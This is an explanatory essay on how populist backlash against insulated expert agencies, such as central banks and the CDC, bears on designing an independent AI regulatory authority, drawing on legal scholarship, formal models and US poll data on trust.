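# Populist Backlash Against Expert Agencies and What It Means for an Independent AI Authority

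## What does it mean to insulate an AI authority from politics?

An insulated AI authority is a public body with binding power over advanced AI whose leaders, staff or budget elected politicians do not directly control. It is modeled on older agencies such as central banks and nuclear regulators. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a US commission, perhaps of five members, that could investigate AI companies, write rules for them and issue emergency orders. He sees a good argument in principle for making it independent to reduce political pressure, but he thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to do so.

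The question is harder for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A body that decided who could build or run these systems would hold power over matters such as jobs and national security, which voters expect to settle through elections.

Insulation means the legal and practical barriers that stop elected politicians from directing an agency, dismissing its leaders or defunding it. These barriers are never complete. Presidents still appoint the leaders of independent agencies with the Senate's consent, courts can strike down the agencies' rules, and the legislature that passed an agency's founding statute can repeal it.

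### Technocracy, populism and legitimacy

Technocracy is government by people chosen for their expertise rather than by election. In practice, the word usually describes one part of a democratic state, where politicians set the goals and experts make most of the decisions. *The administrative state's legitimacy crisis* (Wallach, 2016) traces the American version to the late nineteenth century, when Woodrow Wilson, then a professor, wanted the people's representatives to set the government's goals and then step back. Each large expansion of expert power since then has met a reaction. The most lasting reactions constrained the agencies without abolishing them. A 1946 statute set procedures for making rules, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration required agencies to formally compare a rule's costs and benefits.

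Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and claims to speak for the people directly. Populists therefore tend to distrust anything that stands between the people and a decision, including expert agencies. But a person can object to technocracy without being a populist, as Wallach does. He accepts that a modern state needs expert agencies, but he wants them to justify their work to outside experts and ordinary citizens, overseen by a Congress strong enough to question them properly.

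Both sides of this dispute appeal to legitimacy, a word with at least three meanings, which Feinstein distinguishes in *Legitimizing Agencies* (2024). Perceived, or sociological, legitimacy is the public's belief that an institution holds its power rightly, which leads people to accept decisions they dislike. An institution has legal legitimacy if it acts within the law. It has moral legitimacy if its power is justified, regardless of what the public or the courts think.

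Suppose an AI authority blocks the release of a popular model. Judges may find that the statute plainly allowed it, while millions of users feel that nobody gave the authority the right to decide. Or the public may cheer an unlawful decision. The three kinds of legitimacy also affect one another. Feinstein notes that lawyers who attack an agency's legality can erode public belief in it, and that wide public acceptance somewhat weakens legal objections. The argument about backlash concerns perceived legitimacy, so neither a favourable court ruling nor a sound moral case for the authority would answer it.

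### Capture

Capture is control of an agency by an interest it was meant to be independent of, whether an industry, a party or a leader. The classic account, which Engstrom (2013) summarises, attributes capture to unequal stakes. For example, a safety rule might cost four AI companies $1 billion each and save 300 million people $20 each. The rule is worth having, because the public gains $6 billion and the companies lose $4 billion. But each company will pay lawyers and lobbyists to fight it, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon defending it to save $20, so the regulator keeps hearing from one side.

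Engstrom contrasts this with newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which regulators come to think as the industry does without anyone offering them favours. Such capture could matter a good deal for AI if the people able to judge advanced systems had mostly trained and worked in the companies that build them.

### The layers of insulation

The best-known layer of insulation protects an agency's leaders from dismissal. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may dismiss one only "for cause", meaning stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct, and not a disagreement over interest rates. Many other American agencies had similar protection until June 2026, when the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss their heads at will. The Court kept the Fed's protection by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*, as the law firm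 DLA Piper (2026) explains.

US civil service law separately protects career staff. Managers must hire on merit, may not dismiss an employee for political disagreement, and must follow a detailed procedure before they punish anyone. A scientist who studies air pollution at the Environmental Protection Agency can expect to keep her job when a president with other views of pollution takes office. This protection has also weakened. *AI has no future without credible regulation* (Mukunda, 2026) describes a new employment category, Schedule Policy/Career, that would let the administration strip the protection from 50,000 people in policy roles.

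Congress can also put pressure on an agency through its budget. Most agencies need Congress to approve their funding every year, so a committee that dislikes a rule can threaten the budget of the agency that wrote it. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1993 to 2001, recalled constant threats of this kind when the commission pursued aggressive regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau avoids the annual vote because its money comes from the Federal Reserve.

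The last layer covers the power to make rules. An ordinary US agency must send its important rules to the White House budget office for review before issuing them. Financial regulators such as the SEC were long exempt from this review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators*, the exemption in force before the changes of 2025 also covered their testimony to Congress and their budget requests.

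Few agencies have every layer of insulation. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, searched the founding statutes of American agencies for seven signs of independence, including fixed terms, multi-member leadership, partisan balance and the right to go to court without the Justice Department. They found no feature shared by all the agencies considered independent, not even for-cause protection, and many agencies considered ordinary had some of the seven. They concluded that agencies lie on a spectrum. *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2013) uses 50 structural features to score 321 federal agencies on two separate scales, one for limits on the appointment of key decision-makers and one for limits on political review of policy. An AI authority could score high on one and low on the other. For example, a president might be free to appoint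 a friend to run it but have no power to review its rules.

Some barriers are political rather than legal. Sunstein suggests that if Congress cannot give an AI commission for-cause protection, a president might publicly promise to respect it anyway. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it could hurt the president politically.

### Why legislators give power away

The traditional reason for insulating an agency from politics is expertise. A legislature cannot write a new statute each time a technology changes, and its members lack the training to judge a reactor design or a drug trial. James Landis, the leading theorist of the New Deal agencies, argued in 1938 that specialists with broad authority over their own field were the best and most legitimate answer to the problems of the day.

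A subtler reason to insulate an agency is to make policy commitments credible, as with central banks. A government promises low inflation, but before an election it is tempted to cut interest rates, because cheap credit raises employment quickly and prices only later. Businesses and unions know this, so they raise prices and wage demands in advance, and the promise fails even if the government meant it. Giving the decision to officials whom the government cannot dismiss makes the promise believable. *What does it mean for an agency to be independent?*, by Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that favours independence, cites President Nixon's pressure on the Fed in the 1970s as a case where the safeguards failed. Mukunda applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that companies investing over many years can plan around a rule that hinders them, but not around rules that change every four years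 or at a president's whim.

Legislators also want to shield the authority from short-term pressure. Delaying an AI system would immediately hurt an identifiable company and its customers, while the benefit might be an accident that never happened. An official who faces an election next year has reason to undervalue that benefit.

Insulation can also have a partisan motive. Between 1947 and 1990, Congress created independent agencies more often when one party controlled it and the other held the presidency, which suggests legislators were partly keeping power from a rival. Insulation created for this reason may have few supporters once the rivalry shifts.

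### The backlash argument

Backlash is organised opposition to an institution's authority itself, beyond opposition to a single decision. A company that sues over a fine is not engaged in backlash, but a campaign to close the agency is. Applied to an AI authority, the argument has five premises:

1. Insulation denies voters control over something they care about.
2. The denial breeds hostility to the institution.
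3. Politicians can win by attacking it.
4. Its protections fail under attack.
5. It ends captured or abolished, and is then worse off than a body under ordinary political control.

Wallach argues that when administrative action is disconnected from citizens, they accept it only as long as it meets their expectations, and a disappointment can unsettle the whole system. Voters who dislike what an elected government does can at least replace it.

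Opinion surveys are evidence of whether voters care (premise 1) if they measure salience, meaning how much attention people give AI relative to other issues. People may give a pollster a view on AI but never think about it when they vote. Surveys would also have to show that voters notice who holds the power and want it back.

The most direct evidence for the link between insulation and hostility (premise 2) comes from experiments. Researchers describe the same decision to randomly chosen groups, vary only the account of who made it and how, and ask each group how legitimate it was. Feinstein ran such tests on more than nine thousand people. The method isolates the effect of insulation, but it measures reactions to a short text about a single policy, and people may feel differently after years under a powerful agency.

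Premise 3 is that attacking agencies helps politicians in elections. Wallach observed in 2016 that Republicans had come to treat any confidence in the federal government's domestic abilities as heresy. This is good evidence that politicians believed such attacks would help them. Showing that the attacks did help would require separating their effect from that of everything else the candidates offered.

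Court rulings, dismissals and budget votes show how well protections hold up (premise 4). In the United States those protections are weak from the start because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, an agency's independence comes from statutes and not from the Constitution. Premise 5 is a comparison, so testing it requires records of how long insulated and uninsulated bodies lasted in similar fields, and some measure of whether the survivors still did their job. Wallach thought in 2016 that the movement to abolish the administrative state had achieved almost none of its aims, but he wrote before the removals of 2025 and 2026.

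The argument depends on every premise being true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give all of them together about a 33 percent chance. An agency can also lose its protections without any popular anger, if a president wants control of it for his own reasons. This would be just as bad for the agency, but making it better liked might do nothing to prevent it.

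### The rival argument: capture from the first day

Supporters of insulation fear an earlier failure, one that could begin on the day the agency opens and doesn't require an angry public. An AI regulator would make decisions worth billions to a handful of companies. If a president can dismiss its head at will, anyone with influence over the president has influence over those decisions, and a company that loses the technical argument can take its case to the White House.

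The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that the regulators being discussed in Washington would all ultimately answer to an official the president can fire. Mukunda extends this concern to staff, arguing that without job protection, an engineer who found a favoured company's model unsafe could be fired for reporting it. His example of a regulator too close to its industry is the Federal Aviation Administration, which relaxed its oversight after lobbying by Boeing. Two 737 MAX crashes then killed 346 people.

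That agency sits inside the Department of Transportation, so it fits the argument fairly well. Mukunda's other example, the loose financial regulation before the crash of 2008, fits less well, since the regulators included two insulated agencies, the Federal Reserve and the SEC. Datla and Revesz report that by the 1960s independent agencies had clearly suffered the same capture and poor decisions as ordinary ones, and that reformers then proposed more presidential influence as the remedy. Evidence for the rival argument therefore also has to be comparative, showing that industry or a leader gets its way more often where politicians control the regulator. Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a regulator gave in or was persuaded.

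Defenders of political control also make a principled argument that a president who lets an industry run its own regulator can lose the next election, while voters can't vote out a commission. Feinstein associates this view with Justice Elena Kagan and Chief Justice John Roberts, who see a chain of command from the elected president as a source of an agency's legitimacy.

Not everyone who fears capture favors an insulated agency. Gadinis would have an independent board write safety standards and outside auditors check that AI companies follow them. His model is international accounting, where the profession ran its own standards committee from 1973 until a 2001 reform cut the board's ties to the industry that paid for it. Public regulators gained a veto in 2009, but only over who sits on that board.

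## Why do voters turn against institutions run by experts?

The backlash argument assumes that voters who lose control of a decision come to resent the institution that now makes it. One plausible reason is that the experts did a bad job. Gabriele Gratton, an economist at UNSW in Sydney, and Jacob Edenhofer, a political scientist at Oxford, argue in *The rise and fall of technocratic democracies* (2025) that voters can also turn against experts who do a good job. In their formal model, one majority hands power to experts and a later majority takes it back.

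### Why a majority gives power away

In Gratton and Edenhofer's model, whoever holds the majority can either decide policy directly or leave it to experts, who choose whatever gives the whole population the greatest total benefit. They admit that this idealizes experts, but they assume it because if conflict appears even with ideal experts, bias can't be the only cause.

Their article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, gives an example with 100 voters and two policies:

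| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each of 60 voters | 11 | 10 |
| Benefit to each of 40 voters | 0 | 10 |
| Total benefit | 660 | 1,000 |

A majority vote picks A, because 60 voters each do one point better under it. An expert picks B, because the other 40 voters would each do ten points worse under A, which makes the total for all voters 660 under A and 1,000 under B. (The article prints these totals as 66 and 100, which is ten times too small but leaves the ranking the same.) As a result, 60 percent of voters get a policy they would have voted down, even though the expert made no mistake and has no favourites.

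The 60 might still agree to this arrangement, because they may not always be the majority. Suppose the same kind of choice will come up again after the next election. A member of today's majority has a probability p of still being on the winning side, and gets nothing if she isn't. She can therefore expect 11p points from the later decision under majority rule, but 10 under the experts whichever side she is on. If she delegates, she gets one point less today, because the experts will pick B, and can expect 10 − 11p points more later. Delegating is better for her if p is below 9/11, or about 82 percent. With these payoffs, even a majority that thinks it has a three-in-four chance of staying in power should give some of that power up. Gratton and Edenhofer call this "intertemporal insurance".

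Delegation is worth less as insurance if the issue may stop mattering. If p is a voter's chance of staying in the majority and q is the probability that the issue still matters after the election, delegation is worthwhile when q(10 − 11p) is greater than 1. A voter with an even chance of staying in the majority is better off delegating if q is above 22 percent. If her chance of staying is 80 percent, q has to be above 83 percent. Majorities therefore have most reason to delegate when they are unsure of remaining the majority and expect to keep caring about the same issue, such as inflation or climate change.

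### When the next majority takes it back

The calculation so far assumes the next majority will leave the experts in place. That depends on who benefits from the experts' decisions over time, and the model has three long-run outcomes.

In a stable technocracy, majorities change often and the experts' decisions help different groups at different times. Each new majority expects to need the experts' protection one day, so it keeps them for the same reason its predecessor appointed them. Majorities in a stable majoritarian democracy rarely delegate to experts, either because they expect to last or because the main issues change so quickly that an agency set up to handle today's issue would soon protect nobody.

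The remaining outcome is a cycle of abolishing and rebuilding the agency, which arises when a majority is moderately likely to keep power, the main issue persists, and the experts' decisions keep favouring the same group. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that voters' interests never change and only the sizes of the two camps do. The experts will choose B unless the A camp grows to at least 91 of the 100 voters. While the B camp is in the majority, it loses nothing by delegating, since the experts choose what it would have chosen, and it gains protection against the A camp's return. When the A camp returns, the agency overrules it. Nor does the agency help the A camp in opposition, because the B camp would choose B with or without experts. The A camp therefore has good reason to abolish the agency when it holds power, and the B camp to rebuild it later.

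Gratton and Edenhofer believe the United States and perhaps most Western democracies are in such a cycle. In their account, liberal majorities gave experts and judges more power over trade, monetary policy, minority rights and the climate because they feared later majorities would reverse their policies.

*The democracy seesaw*, published by UNSW BusinessThink, describes the case of Germany's "debt brake", a constitutional rule that limits federal borrowing to 0.35 percent of GDP. It was introduced in 2009 with the support of both main parties. In late 2023 the Constitutional Court interpreted the rule strictly, which wrecked the budget of a coalition led by the Social Democrats and helped bring the coalition down. The Social Democrats, who had helped introduce the rule, then pushed to reform it. This fits the model well, since a party accepted a restraint until it saw that the restraint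 would keep working against it. But this explanation is about a party's calculations and doesn't require an angry public.

The model also doesn't show whether voters would notice their loss or feel strongly about it, only why a majority would have a reason to remove the experts. In the original example, each majority voter loses only one point out of eleven. But the loss can be much larger. If A gave the 60 voters 16 points each, its total would be 960, so the experts would still choose B, and each of the 60 would lose six points. Voters seem more likely to notice a loss of that size, but they would still have to trace it to the agency.

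The model also leaves out the possibility that a government delegates to win the next election, rather than because it expects to lose. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) ask whether electoral pressure gives governments an incentive to appoint central bankers who are tough on inflation.

### Experts who fail

Real experts are less reliable than the ones in the model, and they may not even be more far-sighted than politicians. *Technocratic myopia* argues that expert institutions have their own causes of short-termism.

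Voters also turn against expert institutions when the experts fail. The Argument's *The price of expertise* distinguishes the complaint that elites are incompetent from the complaint that they overrule the people. Its example of incompetence is the Federal Reserve's decision to start raising interest rates in December 2015, in the belief that the economy was near full employment. The article blames the increase for a "mini-recession" and suggests that the slow recovery from the financial crisis helped Donald Trump win in 2016.

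In their paper, Gratton and Edenhofer describe technocratic democracies as "victims of their own success", because they fall even when they deliver the greatest total benefit. The Argument, introducing a podcast interview with Gratton, says that in his theory the backlash is a democratic response to elite failure. These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. An agency can answer a charge of incompetence by doing better work, but even excellent work won't satisfy a majority that objects to being overruled.

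### Do stronger checks make autocracy more likely?

Gratton and Edenhofer think that making institutions harder to dismantle, a natural response to the cycle, can backfire for two reasons. First, strong courts and agencies make an extreme candidate seem safer. A voter who likes the candidate's policies but fears for democracy may decide that the institutions will prevent the worst. Second, safeguards can turn a stable technocracy into a cycling one. If a majority thinks it can dismantle an agency without much danger to democracy, it is more willing to try, and each attempt carries a small risk of democratic breakdown.

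Whether the total risk rises depends on how strongly voters react. Suppose that with weak checks an autocratic candidate wins 5 percent of elections and has a 10 percent chance of ending democracy after winning, for a risk of 0.5 percent per election. Stronger checks cut the chance after a win to 2 percent, but reassured voters now elect such candidates 40 percent of the time. The risk per election rises to 0.8 percent, and the chance of a breakdown over twenty elections rises from about 10 percent to about 15 percent. The total risk rises in this example because the candidates win eight times as often, while each win is only five times less dangerous. If their success rate had risen less than fivefold, the stronger checks would have left democracy safer.

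That condition is hard to meet, because voters would have to know roughly how strong the checks are, and many would have to support the candidate's policies and hold back only out of fear for democracy. As evidence, Gratton and Edenhofer point to some Trump voters who dismissed warnings about him by citing the strength of American institutions. This shows that some voters reason this way, but not that enough of them do. These voters may also have been justifying a choice they had already made.

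Autocratic candidates have done better outside the long-established democracies, in countries such as India, Brazil and Turkey. If weak checks frightened voters away from such candidates, they should do badly where institutions are weak. These countries differ from Western Europe in many other ways, so the comparison can't settle the matter, but it doesn't support the theory, which is best treated as a possibility. The theory does identify a real danger, which is that voters who think the checks are stronger than they are will take risks that those checks won't offset.

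### Zürn on institutions that voters cannot change

In *How Non-Majoritarian Institutions Make Silent Majorities Vocal* (2022), the political scientist Michael Zürn asks why so many voters turned to authoritarian populist parties. His answer centres on "non-majoritarian institutions", such as central banks, constitutional courts and international organisations. These hold public authority but are not run by voters or elected officials, and they justify their decisions by their expertise.

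Zürn traces the backlash to the decades after the Second World War, when the large parties of the left and right moved towards the centre and became harder to tell apart. From the 1960s, trust in parties and parliaments fell. Politicians then, he argues, transferred powers to institutions that the public trusted more, which let them shift the blame for unpopular decisions and reassured foreign investors. These institutions tended to favour open borders, international cooperation and individual rights, and they made such policies hard to reverse. Few people noticed until crises such as the European debt crisis put central banks and officials in Brussels in the news. Voters who disagreed with the policies then concluded that no election would change them, and populist parties offered to speak for this "silent majority".

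Zürn argues that voters resent having no way to change a policy more than they resent the policy itself. People can put up with losing a vote if they might win the next one. Chatham House, a London policy institute, similarly argues that voters could once throw out a government whose economic policies they disliked, but that governments have since moved many of their powers over economic policy to courts, central banks and supranational bodies.

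Zürn checked each step against data from sixteen democracies. An index of the reach of regulatory agencies and international organisations more than doubled between the late 1970s and the early 2000s. He also used 11,810 public statements about borders and international authority, scored from 1 (most open) to 4 (most closed). Statements by legislators averaged about 2.1, those by judges and experts between 1.6 and 1.7, and those by officials of international organisations 1.5. The vote for authoritarian populist parties began to rise in the 1990s, after the institutions had grown, and accelerated after 2005.

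The order of events fits Zürn's theory, but the evidence of causation is weak, and he says his study is not a rigorous test. The correlation between the index and the populist vote was 0.227, so either could account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Both also rose over the same decades, and two rising trends will usually correlate even if they are unrelated.

Another difficulty is that a cosmopolitan outlook was not limited to institutions that voters can't remove. National governments, which voters can remove, scored between 1.6 and 1.7 for their public statements, in the same range as judges and experts. Zürn responds that governments belong to the same elite unless populists control them. That may be true, but then the complaint is about elites in general, which weakens the case against insulation in particular.

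His survey evidence has a similar problem. People who feel they have little say in politics are more likely to vote for populists, and he takes this as support for the final step. But people can feel unheard because of parties and elected politicians without ever thinking about an agency. In eight of his sixteen countries, people ranked the justice system, the European Union and the United Nations all above parties, parliaments and governments. Distrust of politicians can even make people want experts more. Semenova, Dowding and colleagues (2025) found that support for technocrats grows substantially when people see the executive as more corrupt.

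The type of institution also matters. Voigt, in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, argues that these institutions need sorting into types before anyone can judge their effect on democracy. Zürn's index combines national regulators of food, pensions, nuclear safety and the like with international organisations. In the eurozone countries, much of the index's growth came from international bodies. If anger at the EU drove the populist vote there, that vote would be weak evidence about how voters treat a national regulator.

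### Which restraints deserve to survive?

In *The Undemocratic Dilemma* (2018), the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that voters in many rich democracies are right to think they have lost influence, because agencies, central banks, courts and treaties now settle questions that legislatures once settled. He does not accept the populist remedy, though, because legislatures still need the agencies' expertise and no country can deal with climate change by itself. Keeping the institutions leaves voters feeling powerless, but abolishing them would also cause discontent, because governments would be unable to solve problems that voters care about. Mounk also blames lobbying and money for making legislatures less responsive, and reforming the agencies would not fix that.

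In *Is Populism Necessarily Bad Economics?* (2018), the economist Dani Rodrik distinguishes restraints on government that serve society as a whole from those that serve insiders. An independent central bank is the standard example of the first kind, since nearly everyone gains from low inflation in the long run. His examples of the second kind include trade agreements that give investors special courts or extend drug companies' patents. These agreements also bind future governments, but mainly for the benefit of the firms that lobbied for them. Rodrik therefore thinks populists are sometimes right to attack economic restraints, although he considers attacks on courts and political freedoms dangerous.

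In slides prepared for the German state of Brandenburg, Jacob Edenhofer and the climate economist Ottmar Edenhofer similarly argue that delegation serves the majority when it protects the majority from its own short-term temptations, but works against majority rule when today's majority uses it to protect its own interests from future majorities.

The example with 100 voters doesn't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Policy B is better for society in total, and it doesn't enrich a small group of insiders. But it doesn't save the 60 from a temptation they would later regret, because they are better off under A. An agency that chooses B protects a minority by making the majority worse off. There may be an excellent moral case for that, but telling the majority that the agency is acting for their good would be misleading.

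An institution can also move from one side of the line to the other. Rodrik thinks that independent central banks were useful when inflation was high, but that their focus on prices held back employment once inflation was low. After the 2008 crisis, critics of the European Central Bank complained that its policies mainly helped people who owned assets. In the model, repeated gains for one group turn a stable arrangement into a cycle.

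### The economic and cultural explanations

Many researchers explain populism mainly by economic or cultural change, rather than by voters' views of expert institutions. The economic explanation is that globalisation and the decline of industry left many people with insecure work and stagnant wages, and these people turned against the parties in power. The cultural explanation is that populist voters are reacting against social changes such as feminism and multiculturalism.

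Zürn objects that the economic account does not match the differences between countries. Populists are about as strong in Scandinavia as in English-speaking countries, where inequality is much greater. Some of their earliest successes came in France, the Netherlands and Austria, where inequality had risen less than elsewhere, and they have won power in fast-growing economies such as Poland and Turkey. He also asks why people who lost out economically would choose the populist right over left-wing parties that promise them more protection.

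These are fair points against inequality as the cause, but less so against insecurity, because a town can lose its main employer even in a country with a generous welfare state. The economic account also explains the political gap between thriving cities and declining regions, which Zürn's account cannot easily explain. Both kinds of place have the same central bank and constitutional court, so those institutions alone can't account for the difference.

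Zürn challenges the cultural account by noting that authoritarian populism is strong in Russia and Turkey, where social values have changed less than in Scandinavia. Populists also attack the International Monetary Fund, which is not a leading advocate of feminism. And cultural conflict often intensifies after populist parties have grown, so these parties may partly cause it. But he concedes that studies of individual voters find that cultural attitudes have somewhat stronger effects than economic circumstances.

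The three accounts can all be partly true. Job losses or cultural change may explain why someone dislikes a policy, while insulation explains why they blame the political system when they fail to change it. On that view, insulation makes an existing grievance worse, and an agency whose decisions upset few people would face little backlash.

Telling these explanations apart would take better comparisons than we have. Countries made their central banks and regulators independent in different years, so researchers could check whether the populist vote rose faster after each reform than in similar countries without one, after allowing for trade and immigration. Even this comparison could mislead if, as in Gratton and Edenhofer's model, majorities delegate when they fear losing power. Some countries would then have made their institutions independent because populists were already gaining ground,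 and independence and the populist vote would rise together even if independence had no effect on voters.

Reforms imposed from outside would partly avoid this problem. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, for example, required countries joining the euro to make their central banks independent, whatever their governments expected at the next election. But these countries were also adopting a common currency, which had large economic effects of its own.

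Comparing agencies within one country may be more informative. If independence is enough to provoke hostility, food safety and pensions regulators should provoke it too, at least once people learn how independent they are. If populists mostly attack the bodies that decide on interest rates, immigration or trade, then the subject of the decisions and who loses from them matter more than independence.

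## How far has trust in expert agencies fallen, and among whom?

Pollsters often ask the same Americans about a dozen federal agencies at once, which allows comparisons between agencies. Trust in the health agencies has fallen steeply since 2019, first among Republicans and then among Democrats. Agencies such as the National Weather Service have stayed popular with both parties.

### Trust before and during the pandemic

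Trust in scientists has the longest record. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that for fifty years more than 80 percent of Americans had at least some confidence in the scientific community, but the share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022. The share who trusted scientists to act in the public interest fell from 87 percent in 2020 to 73 percent in 2023. In January 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, found that 90 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans had at least "a fair amount" of confidence in scientists. Scientists were still trusted more than business leaders and elected officials.

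The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that advises Americans on disease and vaccines, lost more trust. In 2019, 64 percent of people told the polling company Gallup that the CDC was doing an excellent or good job. By 2021 only 40 percent said so, as Adkins reports in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (2026). The drop came among Republicans, whose positive ratings fell from 70 percent to 16 percent. In 2024, 65 percent of Democrats still rated the agency positively.

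Measured trust depends heavily on the question asked. In 2025, 31 percent of Americans gave the CDC a positive rating in Gallup's poll. That July, 57 percent trusted it for reliable information, according to *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. In the spring, 77 percent trusted its health recommendations in a poll by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, which counts anyone who trusts them at least "somewhat". A person can think an agency did a mediocre job and still follow its advice on measles. Changes within one series are therefore more informative than differences between series. Both the Gallup and the Harvard series were nearly flat from 2022 to 2024, which suggests that the pandemic damaged trust quickly and that the decline then stopped.

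Ratings of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and vaccines, are just as poor. In Gallup's September 2026 poll, 25 percent of Americans rated its work positively, the lowest figure on record.

Evidence on the civil service as a whole is harder to interpret. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes better government, asks whether the federal government is operating better or worse than a year earlier. Among Republicans, the share answering "better" fell from 60 percent in April 2025 to 54 percent a year later, while the share answering "worse" rose from 17 to 28 percent. Throughout that period, Democrats disapproved of how the government was operating. These answers reflect opinions of both civil servants and the president who directs them.

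### Why did the pandemic damage trust?

Commentators often blame the loss of trust on how officials behaved during the pandemic. Federal health officials discouraged the public from wearing masks in early 2020, then recommended masks that April. Many schools stayed closed for much of the following school year, and governments and employers later required vaccination. Critics also complain that officials presented value choices as if science had settled them. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure will prevent, but her training doesn't qualify her to decide how much lost schooling that is worth.

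These explanations are plausible, but the polls can't confirm them. Gallup asked people to rate the CDC in 2019 and again in 2021. The reversed advice, the closures, a bitter election and a change of president all happened between those surveys, and any of them could have lowered Republicans' ratings. Confidence in scientists also fell as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions, so some of the decline may have had little to do with health officials. Separating the causes would require surveys that follow the same people over time, or comparisons between similar districts that reopened their schools on different dates.

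Officials' mistakes cannot by themselves explain the partisan pattern. Democrats heard the same reversed advice, yet 88 percent of them still trusted the CDC's vaccine information in September 2023, according to KFF (2026). Republicans may have reacted differently because they disliked the closures and mandates more, or because they followed politicians who attacked the agency. They may also have started with a narrower view of scientists' role in policy. Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in making policy, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024), and surveys before the pandemic found a similar division.

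Republicans' distrust of the CDC is not good evidence that insulating an agency from elected politicians causes hostility, because the CDC was never insulated from them. It belongs to a Cabinet department, and presidents can dismiss its director at will. Most of its pandemic guidance was advice, which governors, school boards and employers could turn into rules or ignore.

### The "deep state"

The phrase "deep state" translates the Turkish *derin devlet*, a name for an alleged network of military officers, intelligence agents and criminals that acted without the knowledge of elected governments. Americans first used it for subversion by the intelligence and national security agencies, while "administrative state" referred to the agencies that deal with social and economic problems. *Legitimacy and the Problem of the Administrative State* (Thomas, 2026) traces how populist conservatives came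 to use the two terms interchangeably.

The most influential of their theorists is John Marini of the Claremont Institute, a conservative research centre. He worked for Clarence Thomas before Thomas became a Supreme Court justice, and Thomas has called him an important philosophical mentor. Marini holds that the American founders believed human nature has fixed limits. They thought people would always form factions, so a constitution must limit government and keep its powers separate. The Progressives of the early twentieth century rejected such limits because they thought that society evolves and that a state guided by science should meet its changing needs.

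Marini's objection is moral as well as legal. If rights come from historical progress rather than nature, people whom history seems to be leaving behind have nothing higher to appeal to. He documents how Progressives used Darwinian ideas to refuse equal rights to people they considered inferior.

Marini also argues that the bureaucracy protects itself against elected presidents. If he is right, voters can replace the president without changing who governs. Richard Nixon planned to cut the bureaucracy's power in his second term, and Marini says the defenders of the New Deal order used the Watergate scandal to bring him down first. He concedes that even Ronald Reagan changed only how Americans talked about government.

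Historians have answered parts of this argument. Daniel Ernst argues that the 1946 statute on agency procedure was a careful compromise that built long-standing safeguards into agencies' work. William Novak shows that American governments were already regulating fire risks, liquor and disease in the nineteenth century, and that the Progressive reforms answered popular demand. Thomas thinks these replies don't fully address the critique. Someone who believes the Constitution forbids a reform won't be satisfied to learn that it was popular, and Marini places the decisive crisis in the 1970s, long after the period these histories describe. But Thomas also points out that Marini leaves the White House tapes and the congressional investigations out of his account of Watergate, and never explains how the bureaucracy brought Nixon down.

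The argument reached a mass audience through Ned Ryun's *American Leviathan* (2024), which Donald Trump endorsed. Ryun describes the deep state as the Progressives' goal from the start. Thomas sees only a tenuous link between domestic regulators and the misdeeds of security agencies.

It isn't clear how much of Republican distrust comes from this theory. A belief that permanent officials are the problem should survive a change of president, at least until those officials leave. *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (Kiley and Cerda, 2025), a Pew survey of 3,554 adults, found that the share of Republicans with a favourable view of the Justice Department rose from 33 to 51 percent between 2024 and August 2025. Democrats' favourable views fell by 27 points, to 28 percent. Marini's supporters could attribute the Republican rise to Trump beginning to bring the bureaucracy under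 control, but Pew had also recorded smaller swings of this kind in earlier years, when each party's view of the department improved while that party held the presidency.

### Did political control restore trust in the CDC?

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, became health secretary in 2025 and promised to restore public trust in the CDC. That August the administration fired the agency's director, Susan Monarez, after less than a month in the job, and at least four other senior officials resigned. By January 2026 the government had cut the number of diseases it targets with routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11.

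Four poll series cover all or part of this period. Gallup asked about 600 people its CDC question in 2026, Harvard surveyed 2,205 people, and KFF surveyed 1,426. Pew's figures come from the August 2025 survey. KFF's starting figure comes from an April 2025 poll described in NewsNation's *Fewer than half of Americans trust FDA, CDC to do their job*.

| Question about the CDC | Period | Democrats | Republicans |
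|---|---|---|---|
| Is it doing an excellent or good job? (Gallup) | 2024 to September 2026 | 65% to 20% | 19% to 32% |
| Do you trust its health recommendations? (Harvard) | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% |
| Do you trust it for reliable vaccine information? (KFF) | April 2025 to January 2026 | 70% to 55% | 51% to 43% |
| Is your opinion of it favourable? (Pew) | 2024 to August 2025 | 78% to 69% | 33% to 40% |

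Trust fell among Democrats in all four polls and rose among Republicans in three, though by less. The drop among Republicans in KFF's poll could be chance, since the margin of error for each party is about six points. Overall trust fell, and in the Harvard poll it went from 77 to 50 percent, the steepest drop in that series. In 2026, 32 percent of Republicans rated the CDC positively, still less than half the 2019 share, even though their party now ran the agency.

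Democrats could have been reacting to the party in charge or to what it did, and the timing suggests that both mattered. In Pew's 2025 survey, 69 percent of Democrats still viewed the CDC favourably. Most of those interviews took place more than six months after Trump took office but before he fired Monarez. KFF then recorded a further fall in Democrats' trust, from 64 percent in September to 55 percent in January, after the vaccine changes. Gallup's question is closer to a rating of current performance, and Democrats' positive ratings had already dropped to 34 percent in 2025.

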